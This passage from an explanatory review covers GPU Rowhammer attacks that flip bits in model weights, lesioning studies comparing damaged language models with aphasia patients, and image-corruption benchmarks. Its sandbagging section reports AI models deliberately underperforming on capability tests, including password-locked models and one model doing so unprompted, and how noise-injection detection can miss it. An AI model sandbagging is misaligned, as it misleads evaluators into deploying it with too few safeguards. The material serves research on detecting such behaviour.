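Nvidia advised its customers to turn on error correction, which would have stopped GPUHammer. It stores extra check bits with each small block of data, so the hardware can repair any single flipped bit in the block and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000 it slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10% and reduced the available memory by about 6.5%, and noted that it is off by default. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that some cards lack error correction, and that researchers found flips in most of the 25 GPUs they tested with the same type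 of memory as the A6000. Attacks have so far failed to flip bits in two newer types.

A stronger attack undermined this advice after Nvidia had given it for a year, according to Amir (2026) in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, reported about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with error correction off, or about one bit in 75,000. That is roughly 7,000 times as many flips as before. With this many, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, which is more than the check bits can repair.

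With error correction on, the new attack caused about one unrepairable error per hour on the A6000, and each one shut the GPU down until someone reset it. Three flips in one block can also cause a wrong repair, which corrupts data without warning. The group used such errors to gain unauthorized control even with error correction on. Error correction is still worth having because it removes most flips and turns many of the rest into visible crashes, but it no longer guarantees that a model's weights are intact on these cards.

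Error correction also does little about faults in computation, because if a faulty circuit calculates a wrong number, error correction preserves that wrong number. The GPU that Tung's team simulated had error correction throughout its memory, but the defects they simulated still caused about 25,000 cases of silent corruption.

### Rotating the weights

Liu and Chen tried to make the flips less harmful instead of preventing them. Their defence spreads each large activation over many positions, so that no single weight multiplies all of it. A layer multiplies its activations $X$ by its weights $W$. If $Q$ is a rotation, which means that $QQ^{\top}$ changes nothing, then

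$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W).$$

The model can store the rotated weights $Q^{\top}W$ and rotate the activations to match while it runs, which leaves the output unchanged apart from small rounding errors. For example, rotation can turn activations of 6 and 0 into 4.24 and 4.24, so a flip that changes a weight by 1 changes the output by 4.24 instead of 6. If rotation spreads the activation of 6 over 512 positions, each gets about 0.27, which is close to the size of an ordinary activation.

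Random faults made the unprotected Qwen2.5-7B fail in 34 of 1,000 trials. The rotated model never failed under the same faults, and its worst perplexity was 8.43. The other three models didn't fail either. That is weak evidence by itself for the two Llama models, which had failed only once each without protection, but their worst perplexities also fell sharply, from 934 to 6.36 in Llama-2-7B. An older defence, which switches off groups of weights when it detects damage, made all four models fail in every trial. With so many flips, it detected damage almost everywhere and switched off too many weights, although it might do better with only a few flips.

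Liu and Chen also tested the defence against a search that chose flips one after another. Without rotation, eight models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, two of them passed that threshold after 79 and 99 flips, and the other six were still below it after 100 flips. The search did not always find the most damaging flips. It needed at least two to break OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each of which Liu and Chen had already broken with one. A better search might also break the rotated models with fewer flips.

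They next found that someone who knew the rotation would need between 1,906 and 12,197 flips to reproduce each of those three single flips. They point out that these counts are for recreating one particular fault, and that an attacker could look for a different one.

Rotation increased the time the models took to process a prompt by 5 to 14% and to produce each token by 0.5 to 10%. A more general rotation, which other researchers had designed for compressing models, protected five of the eight models about as well. Developers who already use it for compression may have some of this protection without knowing it.

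The defence covers only the INT8 weights in a model's main matrices, not the scales, and one corrupted scale changes a whole group of weights. It also relies on INT8 to limit how much a flip can change a weight. Spreading an activation over 512 positions makes the resulting error about 23 times smaller, which would not help if a flip turned a BF16 weight into $10^{38}$.

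## Comparing damaged language models with stroke patients

Researchers flip bits or remove layers to measure how much performance a model loses. Neurologists, who have studied damaged brains for more than 150 years, also look at which mistakes the damage causes. Several teams have given damaged language models tests based on those clinicians give stroke patients.

Many stroke patients have aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. When shown a picture of a cat, one patient may say "dog" and another "mat". Researchers use lesion-symptom mapping to look for links between such errors and the location of the damage. They outline each patient's damaged area, or lesion, on a brain scan, calculate the share of each brain region it covers, and test whether patients with more damage to a region make more errors of a given kind. Lesions show which regions a task depends on, whereas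 scans of healthy people show which regions are active during the task.

### Double dissociation

Suppose damage A impairs task 1 and spares task 2. The two tasks may rely on separate parts of the brain, or task 1 may simply be harder. If both tasks draw on one shared resource, and task 1 needs 80 units of it while task 2 needs 40, damage that cuts the supply from 100 units to 60 will impair only task 1. No amount of damage to that resource can impair only task 2, so if damage B impairs task 2 and spares task 1, a single shared resource can't explain both results. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is much better evidence for separate functions than either result alone.

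Crossed deficits, where damage to one part mainly impairs one task and damage to another part mainly impairs a second, don't prove that the functions are completely separate. If task 1 depends 80% on part A and 20% on part B, and task 2 the other way round, destroying either part will mostly spare one task, although both parts serve both tasks. As *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* notes, Plaut and Shallice had shown by 1993 that graded damage to a small neural network can produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

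### From a model's errors to a predicted brain lesion

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, used lesion-symptom mapping to interpret a language model's errors. Their database at the University of South Carolina covers 410 people with lasting aphasia after a stroke, but only 214 had sufficient data for the analysis of picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. The researchers sorted wrong answers into six kinds, such as semantic errors ("goat" for "sheep"), phonemic errors ("sheeb" for "sheep") and no response. For each of 24 brain regions involved in language, they fitted a formula that predicts the damaged share of region $r$ from the proportions $e_1, e_2, \dots$ of each kind of error:

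$$L_r = \beta_{r0} + \beta_{r1}e_1 + \beta_{r2}e_2 + \dots$$

When tested on patients left out of the fitting, it explained only 26% of the variation in damage between patients for naming and 21% for sentence completion, even in the best-predicted region.

The language model was LLaVA-1.6, which has 13 billion weights and can answer questions about images. Fridriksson and colleagues damaged one of its 40 layers at a time by replacing weights $w$ with $w(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They varied the layer, the share of its weights they changed and the strength of the noise, then gave each damaged version the same naming and sentence items as the patients. They discarded versions that made almost no errors, stopped answering or made nearly all their errors of one kind. They put the error proportions of each remaining version into the formula, as if it were a patient,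 to get a predicted brain lesion.

To check a predicted lesion, the researchers found the five patients whose errors were most like the damaged model's, averaged those patients' real lesions, and measured the correlation between that average and the prediction. As a baseline, they repeated this 2,000 times with five random patients.

| Test | Damaged versions | Share that beat the baseline | Median gain in correlation | Mean gain in correlation |
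|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming | 1,987 | 67.1% | 0.073 | 0.013 |
| Sentence completion | 2,228 | 68.3% | 0.081 | 0.071 |

If similar errors carried no information about lesions, roughly half of the versions would beat the baseline. The match is therefore better than chance, but weak. For naming, the mean gain is so far below the median that the versions that did worse than the baseline must have fallen short by more, on average, than the others beat it. The researchers report odds against chance of more than $10^{23}$ to one, but that calculation treats the versions as independent, although they are all copies of one model and many differ only in the strength of the noise.

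A more serious problem is that the test might give a similar result without a language model. The researchers fitted the final formula to all the patients, so it links errors to lesions in the same people they used for the check. Given an error profile made up of random numbers, the formula would predict the lesions typical of patients with such errors, and the five closest patients would tend to have those lesions. The baseline substitutes random patients but not made-up errors. Fridriksson and colleagues maintain that the method does not guarantee a match, and that arbitrary errors would produce failed or unspecific predictions. Running the test on made-up profiles would settle this.

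The formula predicted damage to the brain's lower language pathway for model versions that made many semantic errors, and to the upper pathway for those that made many phonemic errors. Real patients show the same pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that the formula may have inherited it from the patients.

The figures above come from the February 2026 preprint. The journal *Patterns* published the research in November, according to Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA como si* (2026). The article also reports Fridriksson's caution that the patterns of failure match, not the actual structures. Fridriksson and fellow researcher Jeff Charney own stakes in ALLT.AI and NXTLLM, companies that hold patents related to the method.

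### Matching error counts and matching pictures

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the South Carolina group next tried to reproduce individual patients' responses. They searched 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise strength, each with 50 random draws. For 79.5% of 278 patients, they found a setting that gave all seven kinds of response as often as the patient did, to within the normal variation between two tests of the same person. Searching so many settings makes a close match easier to find. Restricting the noise to the units most involved in naming made almost no difference, so the matches are weak evidence that naming depends on particular units within a layer.

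A model can also match a patient's error counts while failing on different pictures. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 88 patients with the damaged model on each of 175 pictures. The rank correlation was 0.50 for correct answers and between 0.32 and 0.44 for five kinds of error. It was close to zero for real words that sound like the right one (0.11) and for invented words that don't resemble it (0.08).

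The researchers had predicted both failures, because LLaVA has no stage that assembles a word from its sounds. But garbled versions of the right word, which are also errors of sound, tended to occur on the same pictures for the patients and the model (0.35). The researchers suggest that long or unusual words are hard for both, but that patients fail when assembling the sounds and the model fails when choosing the word. Apart from failures to respond, the patients' most common kind of error never matched the model's.

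Yang and colleagues also describe the same group's attempt to find a double dissociation between layers. Damage to a cluster of deep layers tended to cause phonemic rather than semantic errors, but the opposite pattern was not statistically significant, so half of the dissociation remains unproven. This follow-up lists ALLT.AI as an affiliation of Fridriksson and Newman-Norlund but declares no competing interests.

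### Artificial aphasias

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, researchers at Stanford compared damaged models with patients more directly, without a formula for predicting lesions. They took five models with about a billion weights each and zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of one weight matrix in one layer. They collected 112,426 answers to prompts that tested storytelling, comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 responses from people, five sixths of whom had aphasia.

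| Symptom | Human responses | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Every symptom on the list appeared in the models, but the proportions were very different and the symptoms combined differently. In a smaller set scored by speech therapists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the template of a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model texts. Some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, which partly supports earlier reports of aphasia-like models, such as *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026). The Stanford researchers concluded that the differences outweigh these similarities, and that human symptoms probably reflect how the brain is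 organised rather than the structure of language.

The models and patients differed in repetition loops partly because the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. The researchers found that symptoms involving repetition depended on this setting. The setting is less likely to explain the near absence of word-finding trouble and empty speech.

### Neurons tied to one domain

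In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, reported much sharper specialisation. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a near-identical twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated the importance of neuron $i$ as

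$$(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the lead of one answer's score over the other's. A neuron ranks highly if its activation differs between the twins and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

Han and colleagues then disabled the top 0.1% of neurons for one task by replacing their activations with those from the twin problem, and measured accuracy on every other task.

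| Domain of the disabled neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain average because it supplies 20 of the 46 tasks, and so 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain is weighted equally, the within-domain drop is about 19%. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, so a large shared effect is less surprising.

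Language and physical reasoning form a double dissociation. Disabling language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning, while disabling physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Han and colleagues got similar results with zero and mean ablation, which addresses the concern that an activation from the twin problem may push the model towards the other answer instead of removing an ability. They also argue that the domains differ in more than vocabulary, because in GPT-2, which can represent word meanings but fails the reasoning tasks, language was separate from reasoning but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

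### How localised the functions are

In all three studies, the location of the damage affected the kind of error. In the South Carolina and Stanford results, however, the differences between layers or weight matrices were gradual, with much overlap. In the Stanford study, damage to attention produced symptoms in 56.8% of answers and damage to MLPs in 59.4%, and the mix of symptoms differed only modestly.

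The two groups also got different results about which layers are most sensitive to damage. In the February study, the first five layers of LLaVA tolerated noise well, and semantic errors peaked when the noise was in layers 8 to 20. The Stanford models depended most on their early layers, and damage in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. The models, tasks and kinds of damage all differed, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results. Size alone can change the result, since the Stanford researchers had to damage several layers at once to produce clear symptoms in a model with 7 billion weights.

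The sharper result from Han and colleagues could be consistent with the other two. They found the neurons for all four domains mostly in the same middle and late layers, so damaging a whole layer would affect several domains at once. They also separated language from reasoning, while the other two groups looked for divisions within language.

Language functions seem to be much less sharply divided among the parts of a language model than among the parts of a brain. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), from the University of Southern California and other institutions, describes a search for attention heads whose removal made a model tell a story like a patient with a particular aphasia. The targets included Broca's aphasia, in which grammar is broken, and Wernicke's, in which speech is fluent but incoherent. The search often succeeded, but for a given model and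 task, the heads found for one of these two aphasias overlapped heavily with those found for the other, typically by 54% of the smaller set. On new prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language but produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. A lesion found by searching for one symptom on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model has a part dedicated to the impaired function.

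### What the damaged part was doing

Even if a brain and a model reliably made the same errors, they could be failing for different reasons. In an example from Fridriksson and colleagues, a patient who says nothing may be engaged in the task but unable to retrieve the word, while a model may give no usable answer because its probabilities have collapsed. They reasonably argue that finding such differences is a strength of their method, because it doesn't assume that the two systems work alike. However, error counts alone can't reveal these differences.

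A lesion shows that a part was needed, but not what it did. For example, removing one super weight from Llama-7B ruins its answers, but the weight seems to help supply a constant that later layers use, not to store language. Self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the damage, can also make an important part look unnecessary. The Stanford researchers therefore treat their symptom profiles as the results of a stress test, not as descriptions of what each part normally does.

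Severe damage can also make a general loss of ability look selective. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends comparing lesions that are in different places but harm overall language modelling equally. The Stanford researchers ran a similar check, comparing attention and MLP lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, and the two still produced different mixes of symptoms.

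Neurologists face the same difficulty with the brain. They long linked Wernicke's area only to understanding language, but *Where Does Language Originate in the Brain?* (Hashemi, 2026) reported in November that new research suggests it also matters for producing speech.

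## Adding noise to weights to find abilities a model is hiding

Damaging a model usually lowers its score, but it can raise the score of a model that is performing below its ability. Deliberately underperforming on a test of abilities is called sandbagging. It worries evaluators because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a model that hid such an ability might be deployed with too few.

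### Why noise might raise a score

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed detecting sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. They argued that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already showing its full ability, but may disrupt a sandbagging model's tendency to underperform while leaving much of its ability intact. They allowed for rare improvements in models that aren't sandbagging, because noise consistently raised scores on one part of a test of models' self-knowledge.

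Adding noise reveals a hidden ability only if it breaks the model's tendency to hide the ability before it breaks the ability itself. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of open questions but answers only 30%. If weak noise removes the tendency and a tenth of the ability, the score rises to 72%. If the tendency breaks only under noise strong enough to destroy 60% of the ability, the score rises to just 32%, and the tester would probably not notice the change. The tendency isn't guaranteed to be more fragile than the ability, and only experiments can show whether it is.

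### The procedure and the first results

The tester makes noisy copies of the model by changing its weights $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ contains a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The tester starts with weak noise and increases it in steps, with five different draws of $\varepsilon$ at each strength, and gives every copy the same questions. The result is the ratio

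$$\xi = \frac{\text{best score of any noisy copy}}{\text{score without noise}}.$$

Adding noise to weights is a form of model tampering, which evaluators also use to test safeguards. The tester needs permission to change the weights and a way to score the answers, but doesn't need to know how the model works inside.

In the tests by Tice and colleagues, models that were not sandbagging typically had ratios of about 1.00 to 1.14. Models prompted to underperform improved much more. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated this test for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), such models typically had a ratio of about 2.

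Tice and colleagues also tested password-locked models, which researchers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets the researchers check that the ability is still there. Noise recovered only part of it. The most realistic case was Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, which underperformed in one setting without being told to. This is closer to what evaluators fear than a model following an instruction to fail. Noise restored Mistral Large's full performance, but this result comes from only one model in one setting.

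The result depends on the random draw of noise as well as its strength. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication, instructed Qwen2.5-1.5B to underperform on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only some draws of noise restored the model's ability. A tester therefore needs to try several draws, but each extra one also increases the probability of getting a high score by chance.

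### How the ratio can mislead

The ratio can exceed 1 even if noise has no effect, because it uses the best of many runs. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right on average, and a tester runs it 50 times (ten strengths with five draws each). If the runs vary independently, the best will score about 71, for a ratio of 1.18. Real runs vary less because weakly perturbed copies tend to get the same questions right. Even so, luck may explain part of the range from 1.00 to 1.14.

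The problem is worse when the baseline is near zero. If the model gets only 2 of 100 questions right on average, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 50 runs gets 6 or more right. The ratio is then at least 3, which is higher than is typical for models instructed to underperform, yet it can come from only four extra correct answers. Using more questions makes such chance results rarer, and reporting the gain in percentage points would show that it is small.

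A high ratio can also come from guessing. If a model instructed to fail scores 5% on four-option questions, noise that reduces it to random guessing will raise its score to 25%, for a ratio of 5. The tester would be right to suspect sandbagging, since a model can hardly score that far below chance without knowing which answers to avoid, but the 25% score doesn't measure how much the model knows.

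### The UK AI Security Institute's audit

Most of the audit was a contest in which a red team produced five models, two of them sandbagging, and a blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained them. The two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a hacking exercise. To provoke false alarms, the red team also trained some models to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when the rules allowed it to train the models.

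Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the contest, when they already knew the answers. They used a kind of noise that takes less computation and changes each weight matrix in a few random directions. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the individual ratios varied widely, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios followed a bell curve, a cut-off at 1.14, the top of the ordinary range found by Tice and colleagues, would catch only about a third of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 9% of the others.

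The ratios were low partly because the models had less hidden ability to recover. Cedar scored 75% on a set of reasoning problems without the password and 90% with it, so full recovery would have given a ratio of only 1.20. Noise raised its score on these problems by up to a quarter, but it often raised the scores of unlocked models too. On the hacking exercise, Cedar scored 31% without the password and 58% with it, so full recovery would have given a ratio of 1.87.

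Noise also did not distinguish deliberate underperformance from accidental loss. Oak scored 80% on the reasoning problems with or without the password, compared with 88% for the original Llama. The red team had not meant to hide Oak's ability on these problems, but noise still improved its score significantly. Across models and tasks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.74 with how far a model had fallen below the original Llama, and the trend was similar with and without the password. Some of that correlation arises because a baseline score that is low by chance increases both the apparent fall and the ratio. A high ratio still seems to show that a model can do better, but not whether it is underperforming deliberately.

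The table compares noise with the main methods that the blue team used.

| Method | Where a model was sandbagging | Where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's answers | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Oak improved most, Cedar little | Some models improved more than Cedar |
| Probes for deception | Flagged Cedar but not Oak | Odd habits caused false alarms |
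| Training on one correct example | Restored full performance in both models | Some scores also rose |
| Noise in the weights | Average ratio of 1.094 | Average ratio of 1.038 |

Training on a single correct example worked best. It raised Cedar's score on the reasoning problems from 75% to 92%, slightly above its score with the password. But it also raised one honest model's score on science questions from 55% to 65%, which misled the blue team. Taylor and colleagues judged that, with great effort, adding noise might have worked almost as well, though with false alarms. They recommended that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging rather than rely on detecting it.

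Noise might also help train sandbagging away, as a post titled *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* proposes. Noise usually spoils some answers, but evaluators can often measure performance on the tasks where sandbagging is a concern, so they could pick out the good answers. Noise has been less useful for uncovering secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), adding noise to the activations of one layer did not significantly help auditors find out what three models had learned to conceal.

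### Ordinary models that improve with noise

The test also assumes that ordinary models don't gain much from noise. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that such models often do. They made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models and counted how many scored at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

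At a share of 64%, the chance that at least one of five draws matches or beats the original is

$$1 - 0.36^5 = 99.4\%.$$

A ratio of 1 or more is therefore almost guaranteed in a model like this, and only the size of the gain can suggest sandbagging. Copies whose ability had not changed would match or beat the original about half the time by luck, so the 64% does not mean that most noise helps.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the gains are real. Gan and Isola scored 5,000 noisy copies on 200 training questions, kept the best 50, and had those copies vote on new questions. Because the new questions played no part in the selection, copies that had scored well by luck had no advantage on them. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Countdown rose from 10.8% to 63.6%. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 8.4%, an 84-fold increase but a gain of only about 8 percentage points.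 The sandbagging test uses far fewer copies and doesn't have them vote, so it would usually find smaller gains. But the single best copy of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model also did substantially better than the original.

Gan and Isola argued that these models had not been sandbagging. Their main evidence is OLMo-3-7B, whose score on Countdown rose from 9.8% to 30.2% even though its published training data and methods include no deliberate sandbagging.

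Much of the improvement came from corrected formatting. When Gan and Isola broke down one Qwen model's gain on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Noise that corrects a model's formatting would make an honest model look like a sandbagging one. Scoring answers by their content instead of their format would remove this source of false alarms, but the 12.3-point gain would remain.

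Gan and Isola's explanation is that the weights of a large trained model are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, nearby versions that are better at one task and often worse at others. If so, the assumption that noise doesn't improve a model that isn't hiding abilities would become less reliable as models grow. False alarms should then be more common for the largest models, which evaluators most need to test.

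### Random biases on the output

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and showed that they don't require any change to the weights. They left the model intact and added a random bias to its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens:

$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ contains one random number for each token in the vocabulary, and version $i$ of the model uses the same numbers for every question and every word of its answer. Each version therefore assigns slightly different probabilities to words. As before, the researchers selected the versions that did best on a small set of questions, then took a vote among their answers to new questions.

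On competition mathematics problems, this method raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with noisy weights. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three. Voting explained much of the gain in strong models. The intact model reached 77.7% on the mathematics problems using the most common of several randomly sampled answers to each. In weaker models, selecting good versions also mattered.

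A higher score did not always mean more ability. On a chemistry test of identifying reaction types, noisy copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 24.9%, while voting among the intact model's answers never exceeded 6.9%. But the noisy copies answered 76% of the questions with the most common type, and giving that answer every time would have scored 31.9%.

These results weaken the challenge to the sandbagging test, because the test uses one copy at a time and gains nothing from voting. But the assumption behind the test is still in doubt, because the test selects the best copy and a shift in word preferences can raise an honest model's score. Testers could use random output biases as a control. If these raise a model's score as much as noisy weights do, the rise is weak evidence that noise has broken something inside the model. Dufour and colleagues did not try this control on sandbagging models.

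Dufour and colleagues' explanation is also most convincing for weak noise. At the strength they used, a simple calculation of how the noise shifts the logits reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token, but only 25.3% when the noise was six times as strong. The sandbagging test includes stronger noise, which may have effects that no fixed bias on the output can reproduce. They tested language models of up to 7 billion weights and don't rule out that useful specialists exist near the weights of larger ones.

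A third account, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026), argues that each behaviour appears within a certain region of possible weights near the original, and that random noise reaches that region only if it is wide. This would explain why so many copies improve on some tasks. It would also mean that noise can miss a hidden ability that only a narrow range of changes would bring out, so a low ratio is not good evidence that a model has no hidden abilities.

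## Slightly altered images: random corruption and worst-case change

A tester can also leave the network intact and alter the images it receives. Fog or a shaky camera degrades an image by accident, while an attacker searches for the small change that does the most harm. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary ImageNet classifier that correctly labels 39.5% of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs. If an attacker may change every colour value in a photograph by up to 4 steps out of 255, the same classifier labels none correctly.

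### ImageNet-C

The standard test of accidental damage is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog, brightness
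- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. The score therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images a network gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

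$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{E_{1,c} + E_{2,c} + \dots + E_{5,c}}{E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{1,c} + E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{2,c} + \dots + E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{5,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. In 2019, VGG-19 scored 88.9, ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and the much larger ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2.

Newer networks also made fewer errors on clean images, which lowers the mCE even if corruption adds just as many errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore subtracted each network's clean error before dividing. On this relative score ResNet-50 got 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, and they concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two.

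That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. In RobustBench's tables, corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 39.5% and AlexNet's from 56.2% to 21.1%, losses of 37 and 35 points. But ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its accuracy and AlexNet only 38%, so by that measure ResNet-50 looks clearly more robust. ResNeXt-101 improved even on the relative score, with 80.1.

The file format can also distort the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the altered photographs as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on the most severe Gaussian noise. The network scored 57% when they added the noise themselves and 10% on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

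Networks have improved greatly since 2019. The classifier in *DINOv3* (2025), built on a network with 7 billion weights that learned from unlabelled images, scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, the best result among the networks compared in that paper. It labelled at least 80% of the corrupted images correctly, whether the score is a plain error rate or an mCE, compared with 88.4% of clean ones. Very large collections of training images probably include many dark, blurred and foggy pictures, so these corruptions may no longer be new to such a network.

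Researchers still use ImageNet-C, often alongside newer sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also uses one set with 10 new corruptions and another with 12 that take account of a scene's three-dimensional shape. The highest severity may be too harsh to be informative, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because it often hides the object completely. Its tests of CLIP, a network that links images with text, showed a visible decline from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise.

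Accuracy on clean images may also be a worse guide to robustness than it was in 2019. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark in which accuracy and robustness to 14 corruptions were only weakly correlated across models that answer questions about images.

### Robustness curves for random noise

Five severities give a coarse damage curve. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, draw a much finer one. They add Gaussian noise to a network's inputs, scaled to how much each input normally varies, and raise its strength $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each strength they draw the noise many times and find the level $\theta$ that the network's error stays below in 95% of draws:

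$$\rho(\sigma) = \min\{\theta : P(\text{error}_\sigma \le \theta) \ge 0.95\}$$

The robustness curve plots $\rho(\sigma)$ divided by the network's error without noise. For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the right answer and so changes when the network loses confidence, even before its answer changes.

Only one of their five data sets, the MNIST handwritten digits, consisted of raw images. The bound reached twice the baseline error at a noise strength of 0.15 when noise was added to every pixel, and at 0.46 when it was added to a random quarter of them. The curves were S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and levelling off once the network had little accuracy left to lose.

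Dividing the error by the baseline error makes accurate networks look fragile. The digit network's baseline error was 0.0137 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, so a doubled error was still below 0.03.

Levene and Harris also rank the data sets with an index, but the curves themselves are more useful because the index uses each curve's shape and ignores its height. The index gives 0.99 out of 1 to a network that predicts cancer death rates and 0.28 to one that diagnoses heart disease. Yet the bound for the cancer network had doubled by a strength of about 0.05, while the bound for the heart disease network had not doubled even at 1.

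### Several alterations at once

A photograph can be dark, blurred and badly framed at the same time. If a network gets 90% of images right under one alteration, 80% under another and 70% under a third, and the three act independently, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three. But alterations often don't act independently, and the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all.

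*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the network's accuracy on most of the combinations. Three alterations with six levels each (none, and severities 1 to 5) give $6^3 = 216$ combinations. The method runs the 91 that involve at most two alterations. It then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of a collection of decision trees, to estimate accuracy on the 125 that involve all three.

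Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one language task. The estimates had an overall error below 7%, but in the hardest region, where all three alterations had a severity of at least 3, the error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task. The method needed 58% fewer runs of the network than full testing, and on most tasks it saved more by ending a test once its score had settled. The saving would grow with more alterations, but they tested no more than four together. All 15 ImageNet-C corruptions would give about 470 billion combinations, of which only 2,701 involve at most two corruptions.

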